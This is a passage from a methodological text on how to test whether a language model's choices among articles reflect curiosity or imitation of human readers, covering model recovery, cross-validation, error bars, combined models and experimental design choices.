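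Several sessions can provide stronger evidence than one if they are independent and have the same source. With the invented percentages and equal priors, curiosity would be 86% probable if the comparison favored it in seven of ten sessions. An even split would be evidence for imitation, lowering the probability of curiosity from 50% to 34%, because the comparison would favor curiosity in about four of ten sessions if the choices came from imitation and about seven if they came from curiosity.

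Giving every model the same prior probability favors the explanation with more models. With five curiosity models and one imitation predictor, for example, curiosity has a prior of 83%. It is fairer to divide the prior equally between the two explanations first, and then among the versions of each.

### When habit and exploration look alike

Some confusion arises because different terms in the models can predict the same choices. When a menu always offers the same two subjects, a bonus of 1 for the subject not chosen last time gives exactly the same softmax probabilities as a penalty of 1 for the one chosen last time, so an exploration bonus is equivalent to a negative habit. Over longer stretches, the two terms predict different choices if uncertainty about a neglected subject keeps growing while the habit depends only on the last choice. But habits can also build up and fade over many turns,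 which makes the terms hard to separate again.

A study by Tuzsus and colleagues illustrates the problem. Its game was a *restless bandit*, in which the machines' payoffs drift, so a player becomes less certain about a machine the longer it goes unplayed. They fitted 21 models to 30 networks and 31 people. In some models, each machine has a habit score that moves part of the way towards 1 when the player chooses that machine and part of the way towards 0 when the player doesn't.

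The networks and people lost about the same amount through poor choices, but the typical person switched machines on 31.5% of turns and the typical network on 14.5%. The model that fitted people best had both a gradual habit and an exploration bonus. The same model without the exploration bonus fitted the networks best, but by a very small margin.

A near tie like this is hard to interpret when one model is the other with a term set to zero, so Tuzsus and colleagues examined the estimated bonus in the larger model. Its median was 1.32 in people and −0.23 in the networks, with strong evidence that the networks' values tended to be below zero. These estimates suggest that the networks slightly avoided uncertainty, whereas choosing the simpler model would have suggested that uncertainty had no effect on them.

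The negative sign is less certain than the difference between networks and people. In a recovery test with 100 simulated players, the correlation between true and fitted values was above 0.76 for every parameter except the speed at which habits change, where it was 0.49. But the simulated values were realistic for people, not for networks. The networks' median habit weight, 16.6, was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average simulated weight.

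When Tuzsus and colleagues simulated choices from the fitted model, it also switched too often. It had therefore missed some of the tendency to stay with the same machine, which may have lowered the exploration estimate. They also note that payoff and uncertainty are hard to separate in this game, because players keep returning to machines that pay well and so know those machines best.

*Parameter and Model Recovery of Reinforcement Learning Models for Restless Bandit Problems* (Danwitz, Mathar and colleagues, 2022) tested recovery for the same kind of game, with habit depending only on the previous turn. The correlation between true and fitted parameters rose from about 0.8 with 100 turns to about 0.93 with 300. Recovery was acceptable for the full model, which included both exploration and habit, and worse for the simpler versions.

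In Wilson and Collins's example, by contrast, the largest model was the hardest to recover. The two studies used different criteria for selecting a model, which may partly explain the difference. With a criterion that penalizes extra terms lightly, researchers can find exploration where there is none, and with a stricter one they can miss it, so it is worth computing the confusion matrix under both.

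A similar ambiguity arises in games with stable payoffs. Among the 50 people whom Aberg and colleagues tested, the average weight on uncertainty was negative. The least uncertain options were the ones a person had chosen most often, so the negative weight could reflect either avoidance of uncertainty or a habit of repeating choices. Successfully recovering models with and without an uncertainty term would not settle which explanation is right. That requires adding a model with a habit term to the table.

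### Bootstrap tests of mimicry

A confusion matrix records which model fit better but not by how much. In *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (2004), Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues introduced a method that uses the size of the difference. The researcher simulates many records from model A, fits both A and B to each, and notes the difference in fit. The researcher then repeats these steps with records simulated from B. The method selects the model under which the difference found in the real data is more likely.

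A model can therefore win the comparison even when the result is evidence for the other model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a flexible curiosity model beats the imitation predictor by an average of 6 nats on choices simulated from the curiosity model. Because it is flexible, it also wins by an average of 2 nats on choices simulated from the imitation predictor. In both cases, the differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 nats. A 2.5-nat win for the curiosity model on the real choices would then be about 4.5 times as likely under imitation as under curiosity.

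The method has two variants, which differ in how they choose parameters for the simulations. The *data-informed* variant resamples the real observations with replacement, fits the source model to each new sample and simulates with the fitted values. The *data-uninformed* variant draws parameters from ranges fixed beforehand. *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method* (Schultheis and Naidu, 2014) compares the variants on three formulas for how memory fades with time, under 54 combinations of noise, sample size and other conditions. The data-informed variant rarely did better than choosing the model with the best fit, and often did worse, so only the data-uninformed variant corrected for flexibility.

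This seems to conflict with Wilson and Collins's advice to match the simulated parameters to real fits. One likely reason for the poor result is that fitting a wrong model to the data brings its behaviour as close as possible to the true model's. Fitting an imitation predictor to curious choices would select its most curious-looking settings, and the two sets of differences would move closer together. But the test favoured the uninformed variant, because Schultheis and Naidu drew the true parameters evenly from the same ranges that this variant used. The parameters of real subject models may not be spread evenly over those ranges. A researcher could run both variants and treat a disagreement as a sign that the result depends on the parameter range.

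The data-informed variant resamples observations as if their order did not matter, but each reading choice in a session depends on earlier ones. The variant therefore needs to resample whole sessions, which keeps the choices in order.

Schultheis and Naidu also extended the method to more than two models. Each simulated record becomes a point whose coordinates are how well each candidate model fits it. In the simplest version, the researcher finds the ten simulated records closest to the real one and selects the model that produced most of them. This would suit a study with several curiosity scores and several imitation predictors.

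### What to do when recovery fails

When recovery fails, the easiest explanation to check is a programming error, which Wilson and Collins call fairly likely from their own experience. A useful test is to simulate very long records with little noise, where models that make different predictions should be almost perfectly recoverable. If they aren't, the code may be wrong, or the models may not be identifiable on that task. If recovery succeeds on these records but fails at the planned length, the experiment needs more choices.

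The fitting routine can also stop at a set of parameter values that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wilson and Collins recommend starting the search from many random points and checking that the best result stops improving as more points are added. Trying a different penalty for extra parameters can also help, since no single penalty is right for every set of models.

Parameter recovery sometimes fails because the fitted model omits a term, even one of no scientific interest. Wilson and Collins simulated ten games of 50 turns with players who learned from payoffs but also favoured the machine on the left. A fitted model without this side bias recovered the learning rate and the sensitivity poorly. Adding the bias greatly improved the recovery of both. If a language model favours the first article on a menu, leaving position out of the fitted model could make the language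 model's response to information look weaker or noisier than it is.

A comparison that confuses two curiosity scores may still distinguish curiosity from imitation. In another invented case, 45% of the records simulated from information gain are attributed to information gain, 40% to learning progress and 15% to imitation. The researcher can't reliably tell the two curiosity scores apart, but can still identify curiosity of some kind 85% of the time. Reporting the result for curiosity scores as a group is then more honest than naming one formula. If the comparison confuses curiosity with imitation, and longer records don't help, the remaining option is to redesign the task so that the two predict different choices.

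### Models left out of the set

Even perfect recovery applies only to the candidates in the table. If the subject model's choices came from something nobody thought to include, the recovery test would not show it. Danwitz and colleagues note that adding a candidate can also change how well the existing ones are recovered, so good results with two candidates may not hold with three.

Wilson and Collins retell an example from Palminteri and colleagues in which neither candidate model was the true source of the choices. The choices came from an artificial player that learned from rewards in a game where the good option later became the bad one. One candidate tended to repeat past choices, and the other stayed after a win and switched after a loss. The habit model fitted better, because a player who learns gradually repeats many choices. But it ignored rewards, so when the researchers simulated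 choices from both models, only the win-stay, lose-switch model could follow the reversal.

After fitting the real data, the researcher runs a separate test by simulating data from the choice model that won the comparison. The researcher checks whether the simulated choices reproduce patterns that the fit did not directly target, such as how soon the subject model leaves a topic it has mastered. This test is needed even if the winning model assigns a high average probability to the real choices.

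In another of Wilson and Collins's examples, one artificial player used the pictures it saw to choose its actions and another ignored them. A model that used the pictures predicted the second player's choices better than the first player's, because the second player chose less randomly. The mismatch was visible only in simulation, where the model, using the values fitted to the second player, performed the task much better than that player had.

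Similarly, both models are probably wrong if the difference found in the real data would be rare among the bootstrap differences from each source. Assistant training could cause this by teaching a subject model to prefer articles that would help it answer users. Those articles might often be both informative and popular with human readers, so either model could win the comparison without being the source of the choices.

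## Comparing the models on held-out choices

If the recovery test works, the researcher can run the same comparison on real choices. Scoring models on the choices they were fitted to favours the more flexible model. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter for each choice, set to the choice itself, which fits perfectly but can't predict new choices. The researcher therefore fits each model to some of the choices and scores it on the rest.

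The usual measure is the *held-out log score*, the average of −log₂ p over the held-out choices, where p is the probability a model gave to the option the subject model chose. The unit is bits per choice, and lower is better. Assigning equal probability to every article scores 1 bit with two articles and 2 bits with four. Many papers use natural logarithms. Dividing their scores by 0.693 converts them to bits, so Centaur's 0.44 on new participants is 0.63 bits.

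Small differences add up. An advantage of 0.05 bits per choice comes to 10 bits over 200 choices, which makes the better model's likelihood about 1,000 times the other's. *Strategy inference during learning via cognitive activity-based credit assignment models* describes such a difference as a crude log Bayes factor. (A Bayes factor is the number by which the data multiply the odds between two models.)

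As with transition tables, a single forecast of zero can make the score infinite. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested small models that pick from a list of options instead of writing text. The software for one of them, Laya, rounded probabilities to four decimals. This gave 192 of the 108,248 human answers in one task a probability of zero, so Laya's score on that task was infinite. Researchers can prevent this by mixing a small amount of uniform guessing, fixed beforehand at, say, 1%, into every forecast.

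Guessing evenly among the options is also a useful benchmark, and models often fail to beat it. Laya did no better than guessing on 17 of Hou's 26 targets. The subject model's own token probabilities limit how well any model can score, because its choices are partly random. If it opens B 80% of the time and A otherwise, the best possible score is 0.72 bits. When a subject model reasons in writing, the reasoning has usually settled the choice before the model names an option, so its probabilities at that point are too extreme. The researcher then has to repeat the whole turn many times and count the choices.

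Token probabilities also remove some noise. The researcher can score every option, not just the one drawn, and weight each score by the subject model's probability of choosing that option. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same approach for ordinary tests of language models and gives an example in which it cuts the variance of the average score by two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because a subject model that opens B 60% of the time would open it more often at a lower temperature, and every time at a temperature of zero.

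### What to leave out

The choice of what to hold out matters more than the choice of score. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) argues that the group of observations left out defines the prediction task, and that no single scheme suits every model.

| Left out | What a win for the curiosity model would mean |
|---|---|
| Single choices | It is better at filling gaps in episodes it was partly fitted to |
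| Whole episodes | It is better at predicting new episodes of the same task |
| Whole tasks | The response to information carries over to a different kind of choice |
| Prompt wordings | The result does not depend on a phrase such as "explore freely" |
| Subject models | Other language models respond to information in a similar way |

Leaving out single choices is the weakest test, because the neighbouring choices remain in the fitting data. *Automatic cross-validation in structured models* (2023) warns that standard cross-validation is generally too optimistic when observations are correlated. For example, if the subject model spends an episode of 20 choices on volcanoes, a fitted model with a separate preference for each episode can learn the preference for volcanoes from 19 of them and predict the twentieth, even if it captures nothing true about curiosity.

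Some studies have a good reason to hold out single choices anyway. In the human data for *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, each person completed only one block of 100 to 200 trials. Splitting each block into early and late parts would have meant fitting the network to people's choices as beginners and testing it on their choices after practice. The researchers instead picked about an eighth of the trials at random for testing and gave the network the whole block as input. This balances the stages of learning between the training and test trials, but the network still adjusts to other choices by the person it is tested on.

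For a single long episode, *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) describes two alternatives. One removes a buffer of neighbouring observations around each test point. The other, leave-future-out, fits the model only to past observations and predicts the ones that follow. Poschl used a third method, cutting each run of 400 choices into five consecutive blocks of 80 and holding out one block at a time. All three reduce leakage between neighbours, but none tests the model on a new episode.

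Research on brain recordings shows how much leakage can inflate a score. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* reports a classifier that detected depression from short segments of recordings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its accuracy was 0.9996 when segments from the same person could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.939 when each person appeared in only one. The researchers also trained a classifier only to recognise individuals, then looked up each recognised person's diagnosis. This scored 1, so recognising people was enough to explain the inflated result. The score was still high when people were kept separate, which means that leakage can exaggerate a real effect as well as produce a false one.

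*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* suggests that the bias may be worse for models that can learn patterns specific to one person. Similarly, a curiosity model with three parameters shared by all episodes can learn little that is specific to one episode, while a model that has a separate sensitivity for every episode, or uses a neural network in place of a formula, can learn much more. Holding out whole episodes should therefore be the minimum.

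The researcher might leave out a task by fitting both models to choices between articles and testing them on choices between questions to ask a user. The sensitivity to information stays fixed at its fitted value, so information gain must be measured in the same unit in both tasks. The tests of Centaur followed a similar progression, from new participants to new cover stories and then to new kinds of problem.

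The same menu often appears in several paraphrases, so the right split depends on the test. To test new menus, the researcher keeps all paraphrases of a menu on the same side of the split. To test a new wording, the researcher holds out one form of the instructions across every menu. A subject model told to "explore freely" may choose unfamiliar articles because people who write that phrase usually go on to describe doing so.

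A researcher can leave out one subject model and predict its choices from the others, much as *The Effects of Individualized Arousal on Recognition Memory of Words* fitted a model to 39 participants and used only the effects they shared to predict the fortieth. The researcher would take the sensitivities from the other subject models but measure information gain on the left-out model, because its knowledge is different. A failed prediction would not show that the left-out model lacks curiosity, since its sensitivity might differ from the others'.

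Related language models should be kept on the same side of the split between fitted and held-out data. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* recommends splitting brain data by family, because a predictive model could memorise one twin's data and use it to predict the other's. Two assistants built on the same base model could cause similar leakage, as could successive versions from one developer.

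### Why error bars come out too small

Correlation between choices in the same episode also makes the result less certain. These choices share an opening article and whatever the subject model read early on, so a model that forecasts one of them well will probably forecast the others well too. The *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Kish, measures the loss of information. It equals 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of choices per episode and ρ is the correlation between scores within an episode. With 50 episodes of 20 choices and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The 1,000 choices then provide as much information as about 208 independent ones, and the correct standard error is 2.2 times the one calculated by treating all the choices as independent.

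This can also happen in ordinary tests. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. Repeated runs cause the same problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that counting several outputs from one prompt as independent shrinks the standard error by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of repeats. With ten runs on one menu, the standard error would be about three times too small.

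For every choice, the researcher subtracts one model's score from the other's, averages these differences within each episode, and calculates the standard error across episodes. Subtracting first, which Miller calls a paired analysis, removes the variation caused by some menus being harder to predict than others. If several episodes use the same menu, the researcher should average by menu instead.

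A likelihood ratio of 1,000 can come with a wide error bar. The ratio measures how much more probable the collected choices are under one model than under the other. The error bar indicates how uncertain it is that this advantage would recur in new episodes. If nearly all of the advantage came from two episodes out of fifty, it might not recur.

Generalising to language models as a group is harder still, because each subject model then counts as one observation. According to *GYROval*, the usual minimum for standard errors of this kind is about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 models, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the standard formulas on fewer than a few hundred data points. A study of five subject models should report five separate results and claim little about the average.

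### The combined model

So far the comparison has been a contest between two models. A more informative test puts both explanations into one:

P(a) ∝ p_imit(a)^α · exp(β·IG(a))

Here p_imit(a) is the imitation predictor's probability for option a, and IG(a) is the subject model's information gain in bits. The sign ∝ means that the results are divided by their total so the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent α measures how closely the choices follow human preferences, and β measures how much each bit of information adds. The formula reduces to the imitation predictor when β = 0 and to the curiosity model when α = 0. Bonuses for position and repetition can be added as before. Poschl's choice rule has the same form, multiplying each action's prior preference by a term for its expected results.

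Suppose the imitation predictor gives four articles probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the last offers any information (1 bit). Let α = 1 and β = 1.5. The first three values stay the same, and the last becomes 0.1 × e^1.5, or 0.448. Dividing each value by the total, 1.348, gives final probabilities of 0.30, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.33. The article that people choose least is now the most likely choice, although the subject model still opens a different one two-thirds of the time.

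Now suppose the informative article is equally often the first, second, third and fourth most popular. The table gives the long-run scores in bits per choice when the subject model follows the combined model with α = 1. Each candidate uses its best-fitting parameters.

| True β | Guessing | Curiosity alone | Imitation alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.89 | 1.54 |

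A direct comparison favors the imitation model in the first row and the curiosity model in the second. But the subject model responds to both human preferences and information in both rows, and only the strength of its response to information differs. The comparison therefore identifies only the better of two incomplete descriptions, while the estimate of β shows whether information gain predicts anything that human preferences do not.

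The popularity rank of the informative article has to vary. If it were always the least popular article, the imitation model with α = 1 would score 2.23 bits, worse than guessing, and the best-fitting α would be close to zero. Someone looking only at that fit would conclude that the subject model ignores human preferences.

A β above zero is stronger evidence when it also helps predict choices on tasks that weren't used to fit it. The researcher estimates α and β on some tasks, fixes them, and checks whether the model with the information term scores better on the other tasks than the imitation predictor with its own fitted α. This guards against accidents of a single task. If the unfamiliar articles in one menu set happened to have catchier titles, β would be positive there but would probably not help predict choices of questions or experiments. It also helps to estimate β separately for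 each task. If its sign were random, β would be positive on six out of six tasks only once in 64 times.

### How errors in the imitation predictor produce a false β

The combined model has a serious weakness, because the fit can attribute to curiosity a human preference that p_imit misses. Suppose people open a certain informative article 20% of the time, but p_imit gives it only 10%. A subject model that copies people exactly will also open it 20% of the time. Raising the forecast from 10% to 20% requires increasing the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. If the article offers 1 bit and α is 1, the fit does this with β = ln 2.25, or 0.81. If the same error occurs on every menu, a pure imitator will appear strongly curious.

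More data would make this worse, since the error bar would shrink around the wrong value. The errors in p_imit don't have to be in a consistent direction to distort β. If p_imit is noisy and people tend to prefer informative articles, information gain also helps predict what people would choose, so β picks up some of the preference that p_imit missed. The only harmless error is when the predictor's probabilities are uniformly too extreme or too even, because α corrects for that.

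Testing on new tasks removes errors specific to one task, but not errors that recur in every task. For example, a predictor built from reading diaries could misjudge people's taste for unfamiliar subjects in every task. The best check is to fit the same combined model to people's choices from the same menus, still using the subject model's information gain. If the predictor were perfect, β would be zero for the people. If their β is 0.8, an imitator's would also be about 0.8, and only the excess above that is evidence of more than imitation. The check depends on how closely these people match the writers the subject model may be copying.

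Habits can distort β in the other direction. In one of Hou's tasks, a model could uncover the payoffs along different routes before the program picked the best-looking one. Looking cost nothing, but four models stopped immediately in all 23,750 episodes and earned nothing. This could reflect complete indifference to information, but "stop" was always the first option listed, and Hou notes that the models may partly have been favouring that position. Shuffling the options would separate the two explanations.

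### The winner must also reproduce the behaviour

A model can have the best held-out score and still be wrong about what drives the choices. In the example from Palminteri and colleagues (2017) that Wilson and Collins retell, the habit model fitted better than the reward-sensitive one but could not adapt when the rewards reversed.

A simplified version shows how this happens. Namazova and colleagues used a game of 100 turns in which one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after turn 50. A player who stays with the first machine for 55 turns and then moves to the second for good would repeat the previous choice 98 times out of 99. A model that repeats with probability 0.99 scores only 0.08 bits per choice. A model that stays after a win and switches after a loss is wrong after almost every loss, because the player usually stays with the same machine after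 losing. With its noise fitted to the data, this model scores about 0.76 bits per choice.

The two models behave very differently when run on their own. The repetition model starts on a random machine and stays there for about 100 turns on average, whatever the machine pays. Its chance of switching in the ten turns after the reversal is about 10%, the same as in any other ten turns. The win-stay, lose-switch model spends about two-thirds of its time on the better machine, both before and after the reversal. It still poorly describes a player who was on the better machine 95% of the time. Wilson and Collins also conclude from the original example that when the model that behaves correctly predicts less well, a better model is probably missing from the set.

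The repetition model's score benefits from everything the player has learned, though the model represents none of it, because each forecast starts from the player's real record up to that point. When the player moves to the better machine, the model is wrong once and then right again, because the record now includes the move. Holding out whole episodes does not remove this advantage, since the model still receives the real history within each episode. In a simulation, the model has only its own earlier choices as a record.

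That is why the winner, even if it is the combined model, also has to pass a simulation check. A fit with a large repetition bonus and a small β might predict long runs of articles on one subject well, even if information has no effect on when those runs end. One test is to give the subject model a summary of a subject halfway through an episode, so that further articles on it add little information. If the real subject model soon moves on and the simulated one doesn't, the fitted model has missed what ends a run.

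The researcher should choose a few such patterns before looking at the data, simulate perhaps 1,000 episodes, and check whether the real values fall within the range that the simulations usually produce. Failing this check is more informative than passing it, since several different models may produce the same pattern. A model can also perform a task well but predict people's choices poorly, so task performance can't replace the predictive score. On the card-sorting test, Hou found that a model called Nox made the most correct choices of seven open models, at 32.1%, but predicted people's choices worse than guessing did.

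### Penalties and ties

Researchers can fit each model to all the data instead of holding some out, and add a penalty for each parameter, as BIC does. BIC approximates the probability of the data averaged over all the parameter values a model allows, and this average falls when many of those values predict badly. BIC is convenient when there is only one long episode. Wilson and Collins accept that dependence between observations can make cross-validation impossible.

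BIC's penalty depends on the number of observations, and it's unclear whether to count choices or episodes. Adding β to the imitation predictor requires an improvement of 3.5 nats if the researcher counts 1,000 choices, but only 2.0 if the researcher counts 50 episodes. BIC also doesn't account for anything settled before the final fit, including the network behind p_imit and any prompts or formulas that someone tried and discarded. Cross-validation doesn't account for these either if the researcher chose them after seeing the test data, so at least one task should stay untouched until the end. But only cross-validation can show whether a result carries over to new tasks.

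Poschl applied a penalty for flexibility on top of the held-out score, which already penalizes it. The most surprising result was one case in which a simpler model predicted choices better than the model that had generated them. The simpler model was ahead by about 2 nats per block of 80 choices even before the extra penalty.

The same study shows why a winning model should be compared with guessing. In one case, a simple reward-learning program made the choices, and none of the three fitted models matched that program. The two best models scored −110.4 and −110.6 nats per block, barely better than the −110.9 for guessing evenly among the four actions, yet the penalty then made one of them the winner.

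If the curiosity and imitation models tie near the best score that randomness in the choices allows, both describe the behaviour well and the task does not separate them. If they tie near the score for guessing, neither explains the behaviour. A report of a tie should therefore include both of these benchmark scores, along with the difference between the models in bits per choice and its error bar.

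It helps to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, for instance 0.02 bits per choice. If the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.01, the models predict equally well for practical purposes. If it runs from −0.06 to 0.08, the interval is too wide to show which model predicts better or to call the result a tie. The interval for β and the smallest β that the recovery test could reliably detect also belong in the report. An average difference of zero can conceal a split, for instance when three subject models favour curiosity and three favour imitation. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend reporting how many subjects each model fits best.

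## Choosing tasks on which the predictions differ

Sometimes the two models fit the data equally well because they make the same predictions on the task. More choices from the same menus would then help very little, so the researcher needs different menus. The researcher can find these in advance by fitting both models to a small set of pilot choices and calculating how far apart their predictions would be on each candidate task. The researcher then runs the task with the largest expected difference.

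### Scoring a task before running it

The KL divergence measures this difference for a researcher who knows which model is true and what its parameters are. Before an experiment, nobody knows either. Myung and Pitt had proposed choosing experiments by how well they discriminate between models, and Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptive Design Optimization*, based the choice on *mutual information*:

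I(M; Y | d) = H(M) − H(M | Y, d)

M is the true model, d is the task, and Y is the set of choices the task will produce. H(M) is the researcher's present uncertainty about the models, and H(M | Y, d) is the average uncertainty that will remain after the choices. *A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) notes that the difference between the two is also called expected information gain. The researcher therefore scores tasks with the same formula that a curiosity model uses to score articles, except that the unknown is which model is true.

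Suppose the two models are equally probable beforehand. If the curiosity model gives article B a probability of 0.731 and the imitation predictor gives it 0.711, a single choice provides about 0.0004 bits of information about which model is right. If the forecasts are instead 0.269 and 0.711, a choice provides 0.15 bits, about 400 times as much. In that case, the probability of the curiosity model would rise from 50% to 72% if the subject model opened A, and fall to 27% if it opened B.

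With free parameters, the calculation takes several steps:

1. Give each model a prior probability and a range of plausible parameter values.
2. For one candidate task, draw a model and its parameters, and simulate the choices.
3. Calculate how probable each model would be after those choices. Record the logarithm of the true source's new probability divided by its old one.
4. Repeat this many times. The average of the recorded values is the task's mutual information.
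5. Score the other candidate tasks in the same way and run the best one.
6. Update the probabilities of the models and parameters with the real choices, then return to step 2 to pick the next task.

The criterion handles any number of models at once, so it suits a comparison of several curiosity scores with several imitation predictors. The starting probabilities determine which task comes first, and *Knowing what to know* examines how they affect experiments of this kind.

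In *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung used the method to study how people forget. Years of experiments had not ruled out any of three formulas for forgetting (power, exponential and hyperbolic) because their curves are so similar. Participants memorised six words, read other words aloud for between 1 and 40 seconds, and then recalled the list. The program chose three delays for each participant based on earlier participants' results.

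In one run, the procedure chose 1, 7 and 12 seconds for the first person, which raised the probability of the power formula from 33% to 58%. For the second person it chose 1, 11 and 36 seconds, and the probability rose to 91%. But only two of the four runs were decisive, ending with the power formula at 89% and above 99%. In the other two, no formula got above 53%. Each run treated the results from five people as evidence about a single formula, although their memories differed a great deal. A study of several subject models should therefore run the procedure on each one separately.

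### What an optimised task can get wrong

Newer versions use machine learning for models that are easy to simulate but hard to calculate with. *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* treats the problem as identifying which model produced simulated data. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024), in *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, considered three candidate models of how people choose among three slot machines. They trained a neural network on simulated choices to estimate a lower bound on mutual information, then searched for the payoff rates that maximised that bound.

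The payout rates that best separated the predictions were unusually extreme. In one game, two machines never paid and the third paid about 60% of the time. In the other, two machines always paid and the third never did. A player who switches between two machines that always pay can't be doing it for the money, but random payoffs would have obscured this.

Valentin and colleagues then tested 326 people, and the optimised games left less uncertainty about which model fitted each person. A model that usually picks the best machine so far, with a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, fitted 45% of people best in the optimised games but only 14% in ordinary ones. People may have adapted their strategy to the game, which none of the three models allowed for. If all the candidate models are wrong, an optimised task can make one of them look right, so Valentin and colleagues recommend using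 several high-scoring tasks that are quite different from each other. They fixed the tasks in advance because they expected adaptive experiments to suffer more from this problem.

Choosing such tasks by intuition is risky. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a study in which Balietti and colleagues asked experts to set two features of an economics game so that rival models' predictions would differ as much as possible. The experts' design cost more and was less informative than the one a computer chose.

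The search can also select topics because of measurement error. Suppose the subject model's true accuracy is 50% on each of 1,000 topics, and the researcher tests it with 20 probe questions per topic. By luck alone, it will score 75% or more on about 21 of them. A program looking for topics that the subject model knows unusually well would select those 21. The researcher should therefore measure the subject model's knowledge again with new questions on the selected menus, and collect new human choices for those menus too.

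A program can only search the tasks it is given. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) widens the range of models, rather than tasks, by having language models propose new families of models while a statistical procedure evaluates them and picks the next experiment. Ideas for tasks still have to come from thinking about where curiosity and imitation would lead to different behavior. Six kinds of task look promising.

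### Whose ignorance the choices follow

The most direct approach is to find topics that the subject model knows about and most people don't, such as the obsolete printer's fault codes, and topics that most people know about and the model doesn't, such as the local election held after its training ended.

Suppose article B would teach people 1 bit more than A but would teach the subject model 1 bit less. An imitation predictor whose forecasts match a β of 0.9 for the human readers gives B a probability of 0.711. A curiosity model with a β of 1 gives it 0.269. If the subject model is curious, the average advantage of the true model is

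0.269 ln(0.269/0.711) + 0.731 ln(0.731/0.289) ≈ 0.42 nats per choice.

An expected log-likelihood ratio of 3 nats then takes about 7 choices, instead of the roughly 3,000 needed when people and the subject model had the same gaps. The wrong model still has the higher likelihood in about 9% of records with 7 choices, and in less than 1% of records with 23.

These numbers assume a fixed sensitivity for the imitation predictor. If the sensitivity can take any value, a negative one would make the predictor avoid whatever people like, and it would fit these menus as well as the curiosity model does. With negative values ruled out, the predictor can do no better than give each article 50%, and the researcher needs about 27 choices. Mixing in ordinary menus also helps, because a predictor that avoids popular articles would forecast choices on them poorly.

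The main alternative explanation is that the subject model is copying a specialist. A printer technician would skip the fault codes too, and the imitation predictor may have failed to predict this because it averaged over too many ordinary readers. The subject model might also open the election result because it has learned that assistants look up recent events, which developers often train them to do.

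A good control is to give the same menus to two subject models, one whose training ended before a particular event and one whose training data covers it. The imitation predictor makes the same forecast for both, because the human readers are the same. The curiosity model predicts that only the first will favour the article about the event. Since the two subject models will differ in other ways, the menus should also include articles about events covered in both models' training data and events covered in neither's.

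The researcher also has to confirm that the subject model learns from the articles what their scores imply. Amayuelas and colleagues warn that knowledge from training can be mistaken for learning during the task. They propose testing whether prediction errors on new questions fall further in an agent that received the observations than in a control agent that didn't. Here, one copy of the subject model would read B, another would read nothing, and both would then answer questions about B.

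### A learnable pattern against noise

In this design, the subject model chooses between two streams of symbols, one that follows a rule that takes time to work out and one that is random. At first they look equally unpredictable. An account of curiosity based on information gain or learning progress predicts a growing preference for the patterned stream, which ends once the subject model has mastered the rule. An account based on surprisal predicts that the subject model will end up watching the random stream. A preference for the random stream would therefore count against only some versions of curiosity.

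The imitation predictor's forecast depends on what people do, and people don't reliably avoid noise. In Ten and colleagues' monster game, one of the four monster families was random. People told to learn as much as possible for a test spent 37% of their turns on it, more than on any other family. People free to play as they liked spent 23%, close to the 25% expected from choosing at random.

Suppose a subject model has mastered the two easiest families and would still gain 0.5 bits per turn from the third. With a β of 2.9, the information-gain model predicts that the subject will choose the third family 59% of the time and the random one 14%. An imitation predictor built from the choices of the people preparing for a test would put the random family at about 37%, although that figure is an average over the whole game and people's choices at this stage could differ.

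If the menu calls the random stream "coin tosses" or "static", a subject model may avoid it by copying the many writers who dismiss such things as pointless. The streams should therefore have neutral names. They should also contain the same symbols in the same proportions, which the researcher can arrange by shuffling the patterned stream to make the random one. Swapping the names halfway through shows whether the preference follows the pattern or the name. The subject model could also recognize the patterned stream by its tidiness. Poli and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with people by using sequences that were learnable but noisy.

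The researcher can make the predictions differ more by looking for patterns that only language models or only people can learn. A model might be able to read a simple cipher that looks like noise to most people, and people might easily see a pattern in a picture's layout that a model can't detect from a text version. The researcher would have to confirm this for each pattern by testing both models and people.

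### Information that has no use, or has a price

An agent may look for information only because it helps with something else. Researchers have tried to rule this out in animals by offering information that can't change the reward. *A neural network for information seeking* reports that monkeys strongly preferred to find out whether juice was coming, even though knowing didn't help them get more of it.

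The most thorough recent example is a mouse study, *Representations of the intrinsic value of information in mouse orbitofrontal cortex* (Bussell, Badman and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature Neuroscience*, July 2026). Thirsty mice chose between two ports with the same chance of water after a 10-second wait. At one port, a smell at the start of the wait revealed whether water was coming. The smells at the other port were unrelated to the outcome. The mice chose the informative port 78% of the time.

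Several controls made other explanations less likely. In one, the researchers swapped the ports, and the preference moved with the information. This check matters because some mice favoured a side. *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking* (Bussell, Badman and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes four of 33 mice that at first preferred the uninformative port and kept going to the same side after the swap.

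The researchers also tested how much water the mice would give up for information by giving less at the informative port. According to Thau (2026), in *Wouldn't you like to know?*, the mice still preferred that port as long as they lost no more than 4 to 6 microlitres. They also chose information 81% of the time in a version of the task that led them to leave both ports before the water arrived, which suggests that they didn't value the bad news just because it let them leave early.

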